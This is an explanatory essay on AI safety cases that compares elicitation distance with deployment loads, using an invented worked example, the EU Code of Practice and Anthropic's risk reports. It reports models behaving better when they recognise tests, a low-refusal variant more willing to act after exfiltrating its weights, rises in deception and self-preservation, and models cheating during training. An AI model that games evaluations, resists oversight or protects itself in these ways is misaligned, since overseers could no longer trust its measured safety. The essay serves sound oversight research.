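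Grading a single reply can also miss harm that builds slowly. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. This matters most for the therapy-like and philosophical conversations in which models drift furthest from their usual character. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they call those experiments preliminary.

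A further problem is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to know it was being tested. Replaying conversations largely avoids this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

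Evaluators can measure loads under realistic conditions, but they often measure elicitation distances with tests that a model can easily identify. If the model behaves better than usual during those tests, evaluators will overestimate both the distance and the margin. They could reduce the mismatch by steering or fine-tuning the model and then running it on replayed conversations, including a separate set from the users most likely to push it towards failure.

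## How could a safety case compare elicitation distance with deployment load?

A developer can compare elicitation distance with deployment load by expressing every load in the unit used for the distance, then calculating how much of the distance the loads use up together. This procedure combines published methods and is not an established standard, and the numbers in the example are invented.

### From a list of loads to a margin

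The developer first chooses a behaviour, a set of test prompts and the highest failure rate the safety case allows, say 1%. It also chooses a reference pressure, such as LoRA fine-tuning on one harmful data set with a fixed rank, learning rate and batch size. One update under this recipe is a reference step. The elicitation distance is the number of reference steps at which the failure rate passes this limit.

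Next, the developer lists the expected loads and estimates the high end of each, for instance the most damaging 1% of customer fine-tuning jobs. A list based only on the main product will miss some loads. The research organisation GovAI finds, in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, that evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard external deployment, with less consistent attention to other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users wider access.

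The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real gap in coverage. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Unusual users are harder to list in advance, but a developer can search for the requests that cause trouble. Anthropic's method for this, abstractive red-teaming, involves searching for categories of user requests that reliably make a model act out of character.

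The developer then applies samples of each load to copies of the exact model it plans to release. It might run a dozen customer jobs and a small trial of the next round of reinforcement learning, and replay long working sessions before asking the test questions. It measures the failure rate with the same prompts and grader as in the elicitation test, then looks up how many reference steps produce that rate.

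Some loads will cause too few failures to measure. In that case, the developer can apply the reference fine-tuning to the altered copy and count the steps until it fails. If the copy's failure rate exceeds 1% after 140 steps instead of 200, the load has used up 60 steps of distance. A long conversation doesn't change the weights, so the developer would put it in the prompt of each saved checkpoint from the reference run and find the first checkpoint that fails.

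These measurements cover only the sampled loads. To estimate other loads, the developer fits a conversion that predicts the equivalent number of reference steps from facts it knows in advance, such as the length of a customer's job, its learning rate and the share of its questions that the original model refuses. The developer then checks the predictions on loads left out of the fit. The omitted loads should include whole kinds, such as every job from law firms, because the trait monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues failed badly when its fitting data had too few dangerous examples.

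### An invented example

Suppose the elicitation distance is 200 reference steps, and the high-end loads are equivalent to 60 steps for customer fine-tuning, 70 for later reinforcement learning and 20 for long contexts. If the loads add, they total 150 steps, which leaves a margin of 50 and a distance-to-load ratio of about 1.33. But if their combined effect is 1.5 times their sum, the total is 225 steps and no margin remains.

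The ratio also gives the strongest interaction that the safety case can tolerate. Here, the model would reach the 1% limit if the combined effect were 1.33 times the sum of the separate effects.

Even the word "add" is ambiguous. The loads might add in reference steps, or their effects might add in log-odds. The two agree if every reference step raises the log-odds of failure by the same amount. If the early steps do most of the damage, so that log-odds rise with the square root of the number of steps, the combined effect is

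$$\sqrt{60} + \sqrt{70} + \sqrt{20} \approx 20.6$$

and it would take 20.6², or about 424, reference steps to produce it. If the damage accelerates, so that log-odds rise with the square of the number of steps, the combined effect is 60² + 70² + 20² = 8,900, which only about 94 steps would produce.

| How the loads combine | Total in reference steps | Distance divided by load | Margin in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
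| Steps add | 150 | 1.33 | 50 |
| Combined effect is 1.5 times the sum | 225 | 0.89 | −25 |
| Log-odds add, early steps do most damage | 424 | 0.47 | −224 |
| Log-odds add, damage accelerates | 94 | 2.12 | 106 |

The same three measurements can therefore support a comfortable margin or none. Fine-tuning experiments have produced both early jumps and late collapses, so the developer can't assume which row applies. It has to apply several loads to one copy, in the order they would occur in practice, and compare the result with the sum.

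The safety case also has to specify which high-end loads could occur together. Later reinforcement learning affects every user of the updated model, but only some users have an extreme fine-tune or an extreme context. If each of these occurs in 1 conversation in 100 and they are independent, both occur in 1 in 10,000, which is still about 1,000 conversations on a service with 10 million. They might also coincide more often than chance, for example if a company that fine-tunes a model heavily also gives it the longest tasks.

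Context loads may not accumulate the way training does. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes alignment as a "consumable resource" that decays as an agent's goal conflicts with its rules in long, complex tasks, so each extra task should reduce the margin further. But in one of the conversations studied by Lu and colleagues, ordinary questions returned Qwen to its normal position, so some of the drift can reverse. The developer should measure the worst point in each session instead of adding up the drift across turns.

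### How uncertain is the margin?

A ratio of 1.33 leaves little room for error. If one load that the developer estimated at 60 steps were really 110, that error would use up the whole margin.

Errors that look modest for each load can also matter a lot when they are related. Suppose each of the three estimates has a standard error of 25%, or 15, 17.5 and 5 steps. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is

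$$\sqrt{15^2 + 17.5^2 + 5^2} \approx 24$$

and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 189 steps, just under the distance of 200. If the same mistake affects all three estimates, the standard error is 37.5 and the upper limit is about 212, which is over it. Some shared error is likely because the developer reads all three from the same reference curve. The distance has its own error too, and these limits leave that out.

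Changing the reference recipe does not change the ratio of distance to load, provided the new curve has the same shape. If a tester finds harmful data that works twice as fast, the distance falls from 200 steps to 100. Each load is then equivalent to half as many steps, so the total load falls from 150 to 75 and the ratio stays at 1.33. The ratio is therefore a better figure to report than the margin in steps. A developer that updates the distance must also update the loads, because comparing the new 100 with the old 150 would be meaningless.

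One cautious rule would require the ratio to be at least the worst underestimate on the held-out loads multiplied by the measured interaction. With a worst underestimate of 1.4 times and an interaction of 1.5, the ratio would have to be at least 2.1, so the loads in the example could sum to no more than about 95 steps. The developer could reduce the loads to that level by limiting customers' learning rates, or by planning a smaller round of reinforcement learning and testing the model again afterwards.

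### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already calls for a safety margin, though not one calculated in this way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to providers of the most advanced models.

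The *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose official English text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers "systemic" risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. Signatories agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether such a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for the possibilities that the model's capabilities improve after the assessment, that the tests failed to bring out what the model can do, and that someone gets round the safeguards or switches them off.

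The chapter sets no number, unit or formula for the margin. Signatories define their risk levels mainly by what a model can do, and may also consider its tendencies. A ratio of elicitation distance to load could be part of the evidence, but it wouldn't be the whole margin. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also calls for "appropriate safety margins" in a template safety framework that draws on the Code.

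Several other commitments correspond to steps in the procedure. Signatories agree to make safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. They must match their elicitation to the skill of likely misusers and to the tools and software the model is expected to work with. When they test safeguards, they also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective in future.

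Before releasing a model on the market, its provider must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release and describes the margin in detail. The provider also describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The provider could use these parts of the report to state what loads it expects and how large each would have to be to use up the margin.

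A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the justification. Further training after the assessment, new tools and new uses can be grounds for an update. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing it. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a set amount of time or training compute.

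The word "materially" matters for a product updated as often as Composer, because a hundred updates together could undermine the justification even if no single one did. A provider could avoid this problem by basing the trigger on total drift since the last full assessment.

The AI Office can now enforce the underlying law. The Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

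### When does Anthropic test a model again?

Anthropic has published more specific triggers for re-testing. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether its models might sabotage the organisations that use them. Much of the argument relied on evidence about alignment, which Anthropic considered very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore considered the argument open to doubt for almost any newly fine-tuned model in broad use, including internal use, until further tests supported it.

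Those tests could be lighter than the original ones. For a model built from the same base in a similar way and at a similar scale, Anthropic suggested repeating three assessments from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the document of test results published with the model. These were an automated behavioural audit, a review of the training data, and a test of covert sabotage called SHADE-Arena.

Anthropic exempted small "patch" runs on a model it had already evaluated. A patch had to use less than 5% of that model's fine-tuning compute, and the company needed good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. The second condition provides most of the protection, because full fine-tuning on just 100 everyday examples can remove most of a model's refusals and would almost certainly use far less than 5% of the compute spent on fine-tuning a commercial model. Applying a patch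 to a copy of the model and measuring how many reference steps it is equivalent to would test the second condition more directly.

Another trigger was training a new model with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous one. This was mainly meant to protect the assumption that capabilities improve gradually, not to limit drift. Both this trigger and the 5% limit measure training inputs, and the same input can change two models by very different amounts.

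The February report also includes direct tests of two fine-tuned variants. One was a version of Opus 4.6 trained to refuse less, which Anthropic uses mainly to test dangerous capabilities. It became much more willing to go along with system prompts in which it had already copied its own weights out of the company. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the range of recent models. The other was Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. It cooperated more often with apparent misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended, but showed little or no change in deception and sabotage.

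These results show that testing the finished variant is useful, because fine-tuning to reduce refusals had effects its developers didn't intend. Anthropic used only behavioural tests here and reasoned that other evidence from the original models, such as findings about internal states, would also apply to the variants. That is plausible for light fine-tuning, but a variant that scores the same as the original on behavioural tests might still respond differently to further training.

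Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately from misalignment present throughout a model's behaviour. Anthropic cautions that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

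METR reviewed the August assessment, but its access would have been too limited to check a numerical margin. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. To check a conversion, outside reviewers would need to apply some loads themselves, or at least see the results for loads the developer had left out of the fit.

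### Why not test each load directly?

The main alternative to converting each load into an equivalent number of reference steps is to apply the load to the model and run the safety tests. If the model fails, the developer fixes it or restricts its use. Direct testing avoids conversion errors and is the better choice for known loads that are easy to reproduce. For example, a company that offers fine-tuning can test every tuned model before the customer uses it, and a company that updates its own model can test each version before release.

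The value of a direct test depends on how closely it imitates the deployment load. Anthropic has studied the realism win rate, which measures how easily its automated audits can be distinguished from real use, and has tried giving the auditing model resources from real deployments. A developer could apply the same measure to simulated customers and long agentic tasks.

Direct testing becomes harder when loads combine. Ten customer jobs, five possible rounds of reinforcement learning and eight kinds of long context make 400 combinations. A developer that could convert between elicitation distance and deployment load could test each of the 23 loads on its own, test perhaps 20 combinations to estimate how strongly the loads interact, and predict the rest. It would then directly test the combinations with the smallest predicted margin.

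Conversion also helps estimate future loads. Suppose a developer plans a round of reinforcement learning ten units long but can run trials of at most four units before release. If trials of one, two and four units match 7, 14 and 28 reference steps, a straight-line extrapolation gives 70 for the full run. If they match 7, 10 and 14, the effect is growing roughly with the square root of length, and the full run would match about 22. Either forecast could be badly wrong if the model learns a way to cheat during the full run that never appeared in the trials. The developer should therefore treat the forecast as a limit that triggers a new test during the run, and should still test the result.

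The case is similar for rare users and long tasks. A developer may have only a few transcripts from a small group of users, or be able to run only a handful of agentic tasks that last for weeks. Even if none of these samples produces a failure, measuring how many steps of distance they use up gives some information, whereas a direct test would record only a pass.

A conversion between elicitation distance and deployment load cannot account for a kind of load that nobody has sampled. If the developer has tested only single agents, for example, the conversion will not include the effect of divided responsibility in a team.

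A developer can combine the two approaches by directly testing the loads it can reproduce and using conversion for the rest, and it has to keep doing so after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises work on alignment safety cases for focusing on justifications written after development and rarely treating the safety case as a tool for managing risk throughout a system's life. Each direct test after release would also show whether the conversion had predicted that load correctly.

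### Could a number create false confidence?

A figure such as 1.33 depends on the developer's choice of behaviour, tolerable failure rate, test prompts and loads, and on how the developer assumes the loads combine. A manager who sees only the final number may take it for an engineering measurement and not realise that a different assumption about how loads combine would have changed it to 0.47. Engineers can often justify their acceleration factors with a physical theory, but no comparable theory exists for language models.

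Martino Lena makes a related criticism of safety claims in general, which is that developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. A company under pressure to release a model could make its margin look larger by leaving out an awkward load or choosing mild samples. Changing the reference recipe wouldn't help it much, because that tends to alter the distance and the loads together, whereas leaving out a load reduces only the total load.

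But a developer makes these judgements whether or not it calculates a ratio. Publishing the ratio with its list of loads lets readers dispute specific assumptions about later training and use, which a claim that the margin is "appropriate" would hide. Unlike a verbal assurance, the ratio can also be tested against measurements. If the conversion predicts 60 steps for a new customer job and the measured value is 110, the safety case has failed the test.

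This reply is convincing only if the developer also publishes the failed predictions and the results under each plausible way of combining the loads. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim in alignment as though it were false. For a margin, that would mean naming in advance the loads most likely to use it up and having someone outside the development team test the model under them.

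A low ratio should also carry more weight than a high one. A ratio below 1 under any plausible assumption is a good reason to delay a release, restrict fine-tuning or run a direct test. A ratio of 3 is weaker evidence, because it covers only the behaviours and loads that someone thought to measure, so a developer shouldn't use it to justify skipping direct tests it can run.
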